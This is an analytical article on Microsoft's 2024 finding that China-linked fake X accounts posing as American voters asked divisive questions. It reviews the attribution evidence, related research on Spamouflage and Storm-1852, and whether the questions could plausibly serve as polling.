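# Microsoft's 2024 finding that China-linked fake accounts asked US voters divisive questions

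## The report and the Chinese influence operations that preceded it

On 4 April 2024 Microsoft reported that fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter), posing as American voters, were asking their followers what they thought about contentious political topics. Its analysts judged with moderate confidence that the Chinese Communist Party ran the accounts, and suggested that the questions might be meant to gather intelligence on US voters. The finding is a small part of *Same targets, new playbooks*, Microsoft's report on Chinese and North Korean online activity, which also covers AI-generated material aimed at Taiwan's January 2024 election.

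An influence operation is a coordinated, often covert effort to shape what a target audience believes or does. These operations usually use sock puppets, which are accounts run under a false identity. In this case, the accounts posed as American voters. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls such efforts "coordinated inauthentic behavior." Its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) explained that the company removes these networks for how they behave, regardless of what they post. A network of accounts posing as Americans would therefore break Meta's rules even if it only asked polite questions.

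US intelligence agencies distinguish election influence from election interference. Influence covers any foreign effort to affect an election, including voters' preferences. Interference is the subset of influence that targets the technical side of an election, such as voter registration. Microsoft adopted both definitions in *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023). The accounts on X count as influence but not interference, since nobody has accused them of tampering with voting systems.

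The finding came from the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks influence campaigns run by states and watches Russia, Iran and China most closely. Microsoft says part of MTAC's job is to add geopolitical context to the technical signals that the company's hacking specialists collect. Meta investigates accounts on its own platforms, whereas MTAC investigates accounts on X, which Microsoft doesn't own.

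### What "moderate confidence" means

Attribution is a judgement about who runs an account or campaign, and analysts attach a confidence level to it. Microsoft published its definitions in *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), a white paper that follows the standards of the US intelligence agencies.

- High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the question is one on which a solid judgement is possible. The judgement can still be wrong.
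- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't good enough, or well enough corroborated, for the higher grade.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable, too fragmentary to support solid conclusions, or from sources that the analysts have serious doubts about.

Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, uses a very similar scale. In its September 2024 report *The #Americans*, the middle grade is "medium", which can also apply when the evidence is open to more than one interpretation. Graphika rates likelihood separately, using terms defined by percentages ("likely" means 55–80%). A confidence level is a rating of the evidence behind a judgement, so "moderate confidence" doesn't mean a 60% chance, or any other number, that the CCP ran the accounts.

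Microsoft attributed the fake American voter accounts with less confidence than it had in a case from *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (2023), the predecessor of the April 2024 report. In that case, it had high confidence that more than 50 news websites, most of them in Chinese, were affiliated with the United Front Work Department, a CCP body that works to strengthen the party's influence abroad. Many of the sites shared internet addresses, and their code often contained identical comments by the web developer. More than 30 of them ran on software from a subsidiary of the department's own news agency, and Chinese government records showed that this subsidiary and another company had registered at least 14.

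### Spamouflage up to 2023

By then, researchers had spent years following one very large Chinese operation, and most of what outsiders knew about covert Chinese activity on Western social media came from it. Graphika exposed the operation in September 2019 and named it Spamouflage because its accounts hid political posts among large amounts of unrelated spam. Google and its security firm Mandiant call it Dragonbridge. Microsoft called it Storm-1376 in April 2024 and Taizi Flood later that year.

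*Pro-CCP ‘Spamouflage’ network pivoting to focus on US Presidential Election* (Thomas, 2024), an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, dates the Spamouflage operation to at least 2017. Its early targets were Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman, and then the protesters in Hong Kong. It turned to the pandemic in early 2020. That June it began to post English-language videos attacking American policy, as *Spamouflage Goes to America* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) reported. According to Graphika, the operation rarely mentioned US elections directly in 2020. It started to engage openly with election topics and to criticize both parties and their leaders only in the months before the 2022 midterms.

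In August 2023 Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages that belonged to Spamouflage, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted ‘largest known cross-platform’ China-linked disinformation campaign*. Rosen (2023) reported in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* that the operation targeted more than 50 apps, including YouTube, TikTok, Pinterest and LiveJournal. Google disrupted over 50,000 instances of its activity in 2022. In 2023 Google disrupted over 65,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Thwarts Over 10,000 Attempts by Chinese Influence Operator*.

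The operation had almost no audience. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* gives the best figures. Google disabled 53,177 of the operation's channels that year, and 58% of them had no subscribers. Of their videos, 42% had no views and 83% had fewer than 100. Nearly 95% of the blogs that Google took down in December had ten views or fewer. Most comments on the videos came from other accounts in the operation, so they were not authentic engagement (views, replies, likes and shares from real users). Meta's investigators reached the same conclusion in a report quoted by Fortune (2023), writing that Spamouflage "consistently struggled to reach beyond its own (fake) echo chamber".

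Google attributed some of this to low quality. The English was poor, the audio was garbled, and the operators forgot to remove placeholder text from one video. They also bought their Google accounts in bulk from commercial sellers. Some of those accounts had earlier been used in other people's money-making schemes and then lain dormant.

In February 2021 Graphika found that the operation's content had reached a measurable audience for the first time, including influencers in Latin America, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. But three years later Thomas still described the operation as infamous among researchers for both its size and its failure to interest real users.

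Graphika at first took Spamouflage's low quality as a sign that no state was involved. In April 2023, the US Department of Justice charged officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, over a campaign of fake accounts run by a unit called the 912 Special Project Working Group. Thomas considers it extremely likely that this campaign was Spamouflage. In August 2023, Meta connected Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement, and Graphika now attributes it to Chinese state-linked actors with high confidence. Liu Pengyu, a Chinese government spokesman, has denied that China was involved.

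Until recently, Chinese operations had relied on large numbers of crude accounts that few people would mistake for real Americans. The accounts that asked the questions were different because they posed as Americans and tried to start conversations. In April 2024 Microsoft attributed them to the CCP but did not identify them as Spamouflage, and the history of earlier operations does not settle who ran them.

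### Fake voters before the 2022 midterms

Microsoft first described this second type of account in September 2023, in *Sophistication, scope, and scale*. It wrote that it and "industry partners" had seen CCP-affiliated accounts impersonate US voters ahead of the 2022 midterm elections, and called this "new territory" for such operations. The accounts posed as Americans across the political spectrum and replied to comments from real users. Microsoft believed that real people ran them under invented or stolen identities. It did not say how many there were. It cited a September 2022 announcement by Meta and a November 2022 *Foreign Policy* article as outside support.

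Meta's findings support much of this. In September 2022 the company removed a China-based network of 81 Facebook accounts, eight Pages, one Group and two Instagram accounts. Part of the network had targeted Americans on both sides of politics. According to The Washington Times (2022), which cited Meta's report, one cluster posed as conservative Americans. It posted memes accusing President Biden and politicians of both parties of corruption, and it supported gun rights and restrictions on abortion. The Jakarta Post (2022) quoted Ben Nimmo, who had moved from Graphika to Meta, describing the operators as "pretending to be Americans".

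Meta also agreed that this was new, but made a more limited claim than Microsoft, calling the network the first Chinese one it had disrupted that focused on US domestic politics ahead of the midterms. Earlier Chinese networks had mostly criticized the United States to audiences in other countries. Meta mentioned one partial precedent, a network it took down in 2020 that concentrated on the Philippines and Southeast Asia but had made a very limited effort to post about US politics.

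Meta's account is weaker than Microsoft's on two other points, the first of which is attribution. Microsoft called the accounts CCP-affiliated and cited Meta, but Meta could establish only that the network it found originated in China. The Jakarta Post reported that Meta was unable to determine whether the Chinese government had a link to the network. Microsoft had its own reasons for the attribution, including similarities to the reported behaviour of the 912 group, and it may have been looking at accounts beyond those Meta found.

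Microsoft presented the fake voters as part of a trend in which covert Chinese operations had begun to engage their audiences more successfully. The network that Meta removed, by contrast, had little success. Its accounts worked in clusters of around half a dozen and posted little, mostly during working hours in China, when most Americans were asleep. About 20 accounts followed its Pages. Only a few people engaged with the posts, and some of those who did called them fake.

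Mandiant published its own findings on the midterms in late October 2022. It said that Spamouflage, which it called Dragonbridge, was trying to discredit the American political system and discourage people from voting. Axios' *New pro-China disinformation campaign targets 2022 elections* (2022) reported that the operators used fake accounts and falsified news articles, and that there was no evidence they had succeeded. One video presented voting as a waste of time. CyberScoop reported the campaign as an escalation from 2020. This is good evidence that Chinese operators had taken an interest in the midterms. It is weaker evidence for Microsoft's claim, because Microsoft contrasted the fake voters it found with the easily spotted accounts of earlier campaigns and did not attribute them to Spamouflage.

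A US intelligence assessment, reported in CBS News' *China showed "greater willingness" to influence U.S. midterm elections in 2022*, also found that China was more willing to try to influence the 2022 vote than in past cycles. The change appears real but small. By November 2023, Microsoft's MTAC described only "light influence activity" by China during the midterms and said that the vote had passed without any influence operation of consequence from Russia, Iran or China.

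The impersonation continued. In the same November 2023 paper, MTAC described China-affiliated personas posting inflammatory content about American candidates, though they had not yet gained much traction. Three weeks later, Meta announced that it had deleted nearly 4,800 more fake Facebook profiles from China. The profiles used made-up names and photos and copied partisan posts from X, some liberal and some conservative. Meta said it had caught them before they gained any engagement from real communities, as 600 WREC (2023) reported. By the spring of 2024, people who followed the subject already knew about Chinese accounts posing as Americans, but the use of questions was new.

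### The April 2024 publication

*Same targets, new playbooks* covers events from June 2023 onwards, and some of its data runs to January 2024. Most of it is not about American voters. It begins with Chinese hacking. A group Microsoft calls Gingham Typhoon had targeted nearly every South Pacific island country, other groups had broken into government and telecommunications networks around the South China Sea, and still others had targeted the US defense industry. The last part is about North Korea, whose hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund the state's weapons program.

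The middle of the report covers Chinese influence operations, and most of that section is about Spamouflage and AI content. It also discusses the Taiwanese election. Microsoft described how Spamouflage used news events. After the Maui wildfires in August 2023, it claimed in at least 31 languages that the US government had started the fires to test a "weather weapon", and illustrated the posts with AI-generated pictures of burning coastal roads. After a train carrying molten sulfur derailed in Kentucky that November, it urged people to consider whether the government had caused the crash.

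The report covers the fake accounts in three paragraphs and two of its thirteen figures. The first paragraph repeats the claim about the 2022 midterms, and the second describes the newer accounts. The third, which is four sentences long, covers the questions the accounts asked. The report mentions the questions again briefly in the outlook at the end.

Microsoft also published a shorter blog post on the same day, written by MTAC's head, Clint Watts. *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* gives the fake accounts and their questions much more prominence than the full report does. It mentions voters in its title, opens with the accounts and their questions, and lists them first among three key findings. It is also more definite about what the questions were for.

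## The fake American accounts and the evidence linking them to China

### From old account to American voter

Some of the accounts that Microsoft described dated from 2012 or 2013 but began posting under their current American personas only in early 2023. Microsoft took this gap as a sign that the operators had recently acquired the accounts or had given new identities to accounts they already controlled.

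Old accounts are easy to buy. *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories*, a July 2024 case study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes the trade. Vendors set accounts to repost generic material for a particular audience, such as sports or cryptocurrency fans. They attract followers by promising to follow back, which some signal with "fo" in the account's name or bio. Then they sell the accounts, and older ones are worth more. One account in the study reposted technology news in 2011 and became active again in April 2024, posting Chinese narratives. DFRLab studied a different pro-China network from Microsoft's and inferred the purchases from profiles and posting histories, so its study shows only that Microsoft's explanation is plausible.

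Under their new personas, the accounts posted almost entirely about US domestic issues. Microsoft's full report mentions drug use, immigration and racial tensions, and the company's blog post adds global warming and border policy. The operators made some of the videos, memes and infographics themselves, sometimes with help from generative AI, and recycled others from high-profile political accounts. Occasionally the accounts commented on topics that interested Beijing more than most American voters, such as Chinese dissidents or Japan's release of treated wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant.

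With this material, the accounts often asked followers whether they agreed. Some posted about a presidential candidate and asked people to comment on whether they supported that person. Nextgov/FCW's *China-backed operatives used fake social profiles to gauge US political division* quotes a post about a recently failed border policy bill, taken from one of Microsoft's screenshots. The account called the bill "a $75 Billion handout to Ukraine and Israel", complained that only $20 billion would go to the American border, and asked, "What's your reaction?"

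Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) included two more posts by fake voters in its section on China. In one, from 10 March 2024, the supposed voter promised to vote for Trump in November and asked followers if they would too. It had 2,949 views. The other, from 9 April, quoted President Biden on being the first in the family to go to college and had 3,221 views. It was posted five days after Microsoft had published its findings, so at least one fake voter was still active then.

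A Microsoft spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that some of the accounts had "doubled or tripled" their followers, starting in the thousands, since the company first detected them. The spokesperson called their effect on engagement moderate, and said it included real accounts sharing their posts or mentioning their handles. Microsoft did not say how many accounts had grown or how many of the new followers were real people. Accounts can inflate their follower counts by agreeing to follow each other, so the shares by real users are better evidence of an audience.

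### How Microsoft linked the accounts to China

Microsoft's attribution method uses three kinds of evidence. Technical evidence includes internet addresses, website registrations and financial ties. Behavioral evidence is how accounts post, share and follow one another. Contextual evidence covers the content and language of the posts, the political situation, and who might benefit.

Most of Microsoft's attributions rest only on public information. The platform, in this case X, holds the best technical evidence about a social media account, such as the email address and internet connection behind it. Microsoft has not said it had such data on the fake voters, so its attribution probably depends mostly on behavior and context. In its white paper, Microsoft acknowledges that contextual evidence is weak because several countries can have the same priorities and one country can disguise its campaign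 as another's.

Microsoft's *Digital threats from East Asia increase in breadth and effectiveness*, the web version of the September 2023 report, contains the most detailed explanation of the link to China, which concerns the accounts that posed as Americans before the 2022 midterms. Microsoft listed three habits that it recognized from earlier Chinese operations and noted a resemblance to a Chinese police unit.

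One sign of a link to China was that accounts posted in Mandarin early on and then switched to another language. Few American voters would do this, but many Mandarin speakers have no connection to the CCP. Old accounts are also bought and sold, so a previous owner may have written the early posts.

The accounts also engaged with content from other China-aligned accounts immediately after posting. A single instance could be chance, but a regular pattern would suggest that the same people or software controlled both sets of accounts. This would be evidence of a link to China only if the other accounts were correctly attributed to China.

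Microsoft also saw a "seed and amplifier" pattern, in which a few accounts publish material and many others spread it. In the network DFRLab studied, for example, ten accounts posted original content and 165 bots amplified it over one year. Most of the bots seemed to serve a single originator, and the busiest originator received 1,938 reposts and quote-posts from them. This is strong evidence of coordination but not of the operators' nationality, since anyone who buys enough bots can do the same.

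Microsoft published one example that connects a fake voter to a specific Chinese account. An automated account that Microsoft considered CCP-affiliated uploaded a Black Lives Matter graphic, and seven hours later an account posing as a conservative American uploaded the same graphic. People often copy images on X, but a conservative voter would be unlikely to find one through a Chinese bot.

The police unit is the 912 Special Project Working Group. The U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, which announced the case in April 2023, alleges that the group's officers created thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites, some of which claimed to be Americans. It also alleges that new members received a guide to creating and maintaining fake accounts, which covered temporary email addresses and told them to interact with other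 users so that they would not appear to be flooding a platform. The group allegedly tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without getting caught. Police headquarters allegedly chose the topics, which included US domestic policy and the unrest after the murder of George Floyd. According to the television station KVIA, an FBI agent's affidavit said that "hundreds" of officers across China were involved.

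These were allegations, and all 34 officers were at large when prosecutors announced the charges. The resemblance is also limited, because the group's American personas were meant to make it look as if people in the United States supported Beijing's positions, whereas the accounts in the April 2024 report seldom mentioned China.

The comparison also suggests a link to Spamouflage, although Microsoft did not attribute the fake voters to it. According to The Record's *Chinese law enforcement linked to largest covert influence operation ever discovered*, Meta's Ben Nimmo confirmed in August 2023 that the social media activity in the case was part of Spamouflage. Graphika's Jack Stubbs was more cautious, saying his company had low confidence in the limited connections it saw in public data.

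When Microsoft described the newer accounts in April 2024, it repeated none of these four signs. It noted that the accounts were created before they adopted their current personas, which shows that someone reused them but not who. It also noted that they occasionally posted about Fukushima or Chinese dissidents. Those posts suggest a link to China, but a real American interested in the subject could have written them. This evidence alone wouldn't justify even moderate confidence in the link, so Microsoft presumably had more than it published.

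The September 2023 signs apply to the newer accounts only if Microsoft found the same habits in them, and it did not say whether it had. Microsoft's blog post describes the fake voters of 2022 and 2024 as one continuing activity, but the full report calls the newer ones "additional" accounts, and their personas only started in early 2023, after the midterms.

A Reuters story published by Free Malaysia Today, *Microsoft says China may have used AI to sway US voters* (2023), pointed out that Microsoft's September 2023 report gave few examples and didn't explain in detail how the researchers had attributed the posts. A Microsoft spokesman replied that the researchers had used a "multifaceted attribution model" and listed the three categories of evidence.

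The April 2024 report also lacks some basic numbers. Microsoft described "a small yet steady increase" in the accounts without giving a total. It gave no count of the questions either, although the blog post refers to an increase in them over recent months. Nor did it compare the fake accounts with those of real partisans, who also repost viral material and ask their followers what they think. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the fake accounts asked an unusual number of questions.

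Liu Pengyu, the Chinese embassy's spokesman, told Nextgov/FCW that the report was itself disinformation and that claims of Chinese influence on US presidential elections were "completely fabricated".

### Similar accounts found by other researchers

Other researchers have identified fake Americans on X and published much more of their evidence than Microsoft did. *Pro-CCP Spamouflage campaign experiments with new tactics targeting the US* (Thomas, 2024), published three days before Microsoft's report, described four accounts linked to Spamouflage that posed as Trump supporters. A fifth claimed to be Greek but regularly posted about American politics.

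The operators made revealing mistakes. One account began in 2020 by attacking Hong Kong's protesters in Mandarin. It stopped posting in April 2022 and returned in May 2023, posting in English. That month it replied to the Trump campaign in Mandarin, apparently because the operator forgot to translate the message. Another account claimed to belong to a 43-year-old man in Los Angeles, but its photographs came from a Danish travel blog. It shared a YouTube video with the word "from" in Mandarin, a sign that the operator's browser was set to that language. It also copied several posts word for word from known Spamouflage accounts.

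The accounts' histories closely match what Microsoft described. The Los Angeles account was created in 2010, but its oldest surviving post was from April 2023. A third account was created in 2016, posted mostly in Mandarin in early 2023, and reappeared that May posting in English.

These accounts drew more engagement than Spamouflage usually does. The account that had attacked the Hong Kong protesters got no engagement at first, but after it began talking to real Trump supporters in mid-May 2023, most of its posts drew dozens or hundreds of reactions. It also joined "follow trains", in which users agree to follow one another. Two of its posts about a new Huawei phone, which it presented as a failure by Biden, got between 16,000 and 20,000 views each. Spamouflage's usual posts on the same phone got little or no attention from outside the network.

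A February 2024 post by the Los Angeles account got more than 416,100 views, far more than the account's posts normally get. It shared a clip from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that falsely accused the CIA and Biden of sending the head of a neo-Nazi group to the war in Ukraine. Much of the audience probably came from the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, who had shared the post in one of his own that got 365,500 views. This shows how far a fake account can reach when a celebrity shares its material.

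Thomas (2024), in *How a Chinese Influence Operation Is Targeting Pro-Trump Communities Online*, explained that the link to Spamouflage could be proved only because the operators had reused old accounts without deleting their history. Otherwise the accounts were almost indistinguishable from those of real Trump fans. The four accounts found were therefore those whose operators were careless enough for an outsider to catch, and the real total could be four or many more. Several days after the first article appeared, X suspended the three accounts that Thomas had named.

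In September 2024 Graphika attributed another 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok to Spamouflage. They claimed to be Americans or campaigners for causes such as peace and human rights. Most did not support a particular candidate, and they criticized Trump as well as Biden. Graphika therefore considered them "adjacent but separate" from the accounts Thomas had found.

The operators of these accounts also slipped into Chinese. A supposed journalism student with "no home in America" wrote the Chinese words for a utility bill twice in a row in a post, then later deleted it. A supposed anti-war activist shared a link to an X community, and the link had a Chinese caption that X had very likely generated automatically. Of the community's 25 members, 11 were among the 15 accounts. The accounts also reshared one another's posts, along with cartoons and videos that several research teams had already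 traced to Spamouflage.

Graphika found that these accounts drew little engagement from real users. The exception was Harlan Report, a separate persona that posed as a conservative news outlet and whose TikTok video mocking Biden got 1.5 million views. On X, Harlan had previously posed as a military veteran in New York, then a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and finally a 31-year-old influencer in Florida. The account had deleted a cartoon attacking Yan Limeng, a Chinese virologist whom Spamouflage often targets. According to the television station KEYT, TikTok removed Harlan's account and X suspended several others.

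Together, these studies strongly support the claim that China-linked operators were posing as American voters on X from 2023 onwards. They don't show that anyone ran a program to poll Americans. The accounts Thomas found asked for more followers and received hundreds of apparently genuine likes and replies, but Thomas did not describe them collecting opinions. The questions Graphika quoted were rhetorical ones in the accounts' bios, such as "is the present America still our America?" DFRLab mentioned polls, but only by citing Microsoft. For now, the evidence for the divisive questions comes from Microsoft alone, though none of the other researchers counted questions, so they may have missed some.

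### Storm-1852

Microsoft did not name a group behind the fake voters in either of its April 2024 reports. That August, Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) introduced Storm-1852, a CCP-linked actor that the company tracked separately from Spamouflage. Storm-1852 had begun making short videos that criticized the administration or mocked Biden. Some had hundreds of thousands of views, far more than Spamouflage managed but still a small number overall.

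Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) described the group more fully in September. Most of its personas posed as conservative voters who supported Trump, while a handful posted anti-Trump content and used progressive slogans. They built an audience by reposting content, replying to comments, "polling users" and organizing follow trains.

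This sounds a lot like the accounts from April, and a footnote to the sentence about polling cites one of MTAC's East Asia reports. Microsoft quite likely had the same accounts in mind, but this is an inference, because it did not say so in its April, August or September reports.

Researchers may also disagree about which accounts belong to Spamouflage. Harlan Report made short videos from news footage, posed as a conservative and lost accounts after publicity, all of which fits Microsoft's description of Storm-1852, but Graphika assigned it to Spamouflage. If the two companies were looking at the same accounts, they agreed on the link to China but not on which operation was responsible. Microsoft reported in August that Spamouflage accounts had posed as student protesters at American universities that spring, so posing as an American is not enough to tell the two operations apart.

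## What the questions may have been for

### Microsoft's two versions

Microsoft gave two different explanations for the questions on the same day. In the full report, it offered two possible purposes, "seeking further engagement, or possibly to gain insight" into Americans' political views. In the blog post, it left out engagement and was much surer that the purpose was to gain insight into those views.

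| Where | What the questions were for | How sure Microsoft was |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, full report | More engagement, or insight into Americans' views | "may be", "possibly" |
| Microsoft, blog post, opening sentence | Polling voters on what divides them, to sow division and perhaps sway the presidential election | Polling stated as fact, effect on the election "possibly" |
| Blog post, key findings | Understanding which issues divide voters, and perhaps gathering intelligence on key voting groups | First part stated as fact, second part "could be" |
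| Blog post, main text | Learning which voters support what, and which topics divide them most | "indicates a deliberate effort" |

Microsoft gave a "moderate confidence" rating for who ran the accounts but no rating for their purpose, so the rating doesn't help to choose between these versions. The only evidence it offered for the stronger wording was that the questions had become more common. Operators would ask more questions if they wanted answers or if they had noticed that questions attract an audience.

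News stories differed depending on which text they quoted. AFP's story, as published by Hong Kong Free Press, used only the blog post, so it included the phrase "a deliberate effort" but not the engagement explanation. The Hill's *China behind fake accounts polling US voters on domestic political issues* put polling in the headline but quoted both explanations. Nextgov/FCW also quoted both, but added that the operation was probably for gathering intelligence, which goes further than the sentence it had just quoted.

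The Chinese embassy rejected the report as a whole. Besides calling it disinformation, its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, told Nextgov/FCW that the election was a domestic American affair and that China was committed to non-interference. *China's influence campaign intensifies as US election nears* (Yang, 2024) reports that Liu repeated in September 2024 that China would not interfere, in a statement to Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. Neither statement addresses the questions, since a government could collect voters' opinions without interfering in their election.

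### What each explanation predicts

The questions may have been meant to build an audience, since X's recommendation system favors posts that get replies. If so, we would expect the questions to be provocative and easy to answer, and the accounts to use other audience-building tactics. The operators wouldn't need to know who had answered.

Operators making a serious attempt to measure opinion would have worded their questions neutrally and asked the same ones through accounts posing as liberals and as conservatives, to compare the answers. They would also have needed some way to tell what kind of voter was answering, because the claim in the blog post is about which demographic groups support which positions.

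The published examples look like attempts to get replies. The post about the border bill called it a "handout" and then asked for reactions. Another, quoted by The Hill, criticized the Biden administration over a missing F-35 fighter jet and asked, "What do you think about this?" The post from March 2024 announced a vote for Trump and asked whether followers would do the same. A pollster would avoid such wording because it pushes people towards one answer. Microsoft also described accounts asking followers to comment, which leaves the operator to read and sort the replies. It did not mention X's poll tool, which counts votes automatically. But these are only three posts, and Microsoft chose which ones to publish.

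Microsoft's later wording also supports the engagement explanation. In September 2024, it described Storm-1852's polling only as a way to build an audience and didn't mention intelligence gathering. If Storm-1852 ran the accounts from the April report, as seems likely, Microsoft had by then either changed its mind or stopped repeating the intelligence explanation.

Some background evidence also supports this explanation. According to DFRLab's *Trends in China's US election interference illustrate its longer game*, China's propagandists have been told to study how influencers win views, and the party's Central Propaganda Department has told them to adapt their material to local audiences. Influencers often end posts with questions. Jasper Hewitt, an analyst at the Taiwanese firm Doublethink Lab, told Yang that when ten other fake Americans the firm had linked to Spamouflage joined in American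 partisan politics, it "might merely be a new attempt to generate authentic traffic". Hewitt was talking about partisan posts in general, though, not about questions.

### One post treated as a poll

The March 2024 post shows how little a question of this kind can measure. Microsoft's screenshot shows 2,949 views and, apparently, 24 replies and 164 likes, so about 0.8% of views led to a reply.

Suppose, generously, that the 24 people who replied were a random sample of American voters. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is

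1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of people and p is the share who give a particular answer. The margin is widest when p is 0.5. With 24 people it is 1.96 × √(0.25/24) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. If half of them backed Trump, the true share among voters could plausibly be anything from 30% to 70%.

The margin of error is larger when the answers are broken down by demographic group. If the 24 respondents were 12 men and 12 women, the margin for each group would be 28 points. To reach a margin of 3 points, which is typical of a national poll, the operators would need almost 1,070 replies, or about 45 posts with as many replies as this one.

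The bigger problem is that the people who answered had selected themselves, and more replies wouldn't fix that. The post began with Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again", and most people who saw it probably followed the account or had similar tastes. If 95% of that audience supported Trump, a thousand replies would give a precise estimate of his support among the audience, but not among the electorate. Some of the followers may not have been real voters either. Counting likes doesn't help, because Trump's opponents have no button for registering disagreement. Meanwhile, American pollsters publish results by age, race, sex and party.

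The questions would therefore have been nearly useless for the purpose Microsoft gave in its blog post, finding out which voters support what. The operators may still have been trying to do that. Chinese influence operations have wasted a lot of effort before, and these operators may have been bad at research.

### The best case for intelligence value

A better argument for the intelligence explanation is that someone who wants to provoke Americans needs to know what provokes the Americans their accounts can reach, rather than what the public as a whole thinks. An account's own followers are the right sample for that purpose.

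An operator could post about immigration one day and the missing jet the next, then compare the responses. Suppose a second post also got 2,949 views but drew 48 replies instead of 24. If the two topics were equally provocative, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. This calculation treats every view as a separate person, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. So numbers far too small for a poll can be enough to choose between two topics, or two wordings of the same complaint.

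Replies also show which users respond. Each comes from a named account, usually with a visible posting history. Over several months, an operator could list the users who react most readily, then aim later posts at them or message them.

Tracking replies in order to get more of them is intelligence-gathering in a loose sense, but a company's social media manager does much the same thing. The two explanations overlap, since an operator who does this will also learn what makes people angry. To show that collecting information was a purpose in its own right, investigators would need evidence of what happened to the replies, such as a report to superiors or a change in the accounts' messages that reflected the answers. Microsoft published no such evidence.

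US intelligence officials believed that China wanted to know more about American opinion. At an election briefing in July 2024, an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, told reporters that China was seeking to collect and monitor more data from US social media, "probably to better understand and eventually manipulate public opinion" (Washington Times, 2024). According to Fox News, officials at the briefing added that China was pulling data from TikTok and other platforms, including publicly available data on users and public opinion.

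The briefing is the best independent support for the motive that Microsoft suggested, but it is weak support for the method. The officials described bulk collection of existing data, which can cover millions of people without asking any of them a question, and neither news story mentions fake voters.

### Chinese operations later in 2024

If the questions had taught Chinese operators much about American voters, their later campaigns should have been better targeted, but only some were. The comparison is imperfect, because the operators of Spamouflage and Storm-1852 may not have shared what they learned.

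Spamouflage showed little sign of understanding its audience. From late April to late May 2024, it used hundreds of accounts to stoke anger about pro-Palestinian protests at American universities. Some posted left-leaning messages in right-wing groups. Microsoft thought the operators were either trying to inflame the argument or had misjudged which Americans would be receptive. Such a misjudgement would be strange if they had months of research on US voters to draw on.

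Storm-1852 was much better at this. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, its accounts quickly began reposting influencers who claimed that Democrats were involved. Four to five hours later, according to Microsoft, they released their own short videos, edited from news footage. The operators clearly had some idea of what their followers liked, but they could equally have learned it from the answers to their questions or from watching which posts did well.

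From July 2024, and more intensively from September, Spamouflage also attacked down-ballot candidates, meaning those running for offices below the presidency, and other members of Congress. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) described campaigns against four Republicans:

- Barry Moore, a congressman from Alabama, whom at least one account attacked for supporting Israel, often in antisemitic language. Some real users engaged with these posts.
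- Senator Marco Rubio of Florida, whom about two dozen accounts accused of corruption.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The accounts began by criticizing Blackburn in late September and were promoting the Democratic opponent, Gloria Johnson, by early October. They tagged celebrities, politicians and news outlets, but got virtually no authentic engagement.
- Michael McCaul, a congressman from Texas, whom a handful of accounts accused of abusing power for personal gain. China had imposed sanctions on McCaul in 2023 after a visit to Taiwan.

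All four targets had publicly denounced the Chinese government, which is a better explanation for their selection than research into voters. Blackburn won easily, and an operation guided by good information about the electorate would probably have chosen a closer race.

US intelligence agencies also thought that China's interest lay in these smaller contests. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) judged that China "probably does not plan to influence the outcome" of the presidential election. The agencies were watching for attacks on down-ballot candidates, like those in a handful of races in 2022. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) concluded that China was focusing on down-ballot races, and described small-scale Chinese efforts to engage Americans on divisive issues and promote negative stories about both parties. ODNI's *Election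 Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) repeated that China wasn't trying to influence the presidential race. According to DFRLab, the likely reason is that Beijing regarded both candidates as hostile.

These assessments count against the suggestion in Microsoft's blog post that China was polling voters to tip the presidential election "in its favor". China could still have wanted to sow division, since that requires no preferred candidate.

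Two details in ODNI's updates suggest an interest in studying audiences. In July, ODNI reported that Chinese government bodies had worked with a Chinese technology company to improve their covert operations, partly so that their content "connects with local audiences". In September, it noted that foreign adversaries sometimes hack to collect information that helps them tailor messages to particular Americans. ODNI did not mention accounts that ask people for their opinions in either update.

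### Data collection in 2025 and 2026

Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have published much more about how Chinese operators collect data on Americans. None of this work identifies the accounts in Microsoft's report, so it is useful only as a comparison.

The closest parallel is OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025), a case study of a China-origin operation that used ChatGPT. The operators wrote social media comments on both sides of American arguments, especially about tariffs, and invented personas of US veterans who criticized the government. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT for code to extract user profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, then for help analyzing profiles for personal characteristics and links to organizations. OpenAI thought the operators might be sorting people into categories.

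This is good evidence that people who ran fake American accounts also wanted data about real users. But they planned to get it by scraping, or using software to copy information from web pages in bulk. Scraping works even if nobody follows the account or replies to it, and most of Uncle Spam's posts on X got few or no likes. OpenAI saw the requests for code but did not report finding any collected data, nor did it connect the operation to the 2024 accounts.

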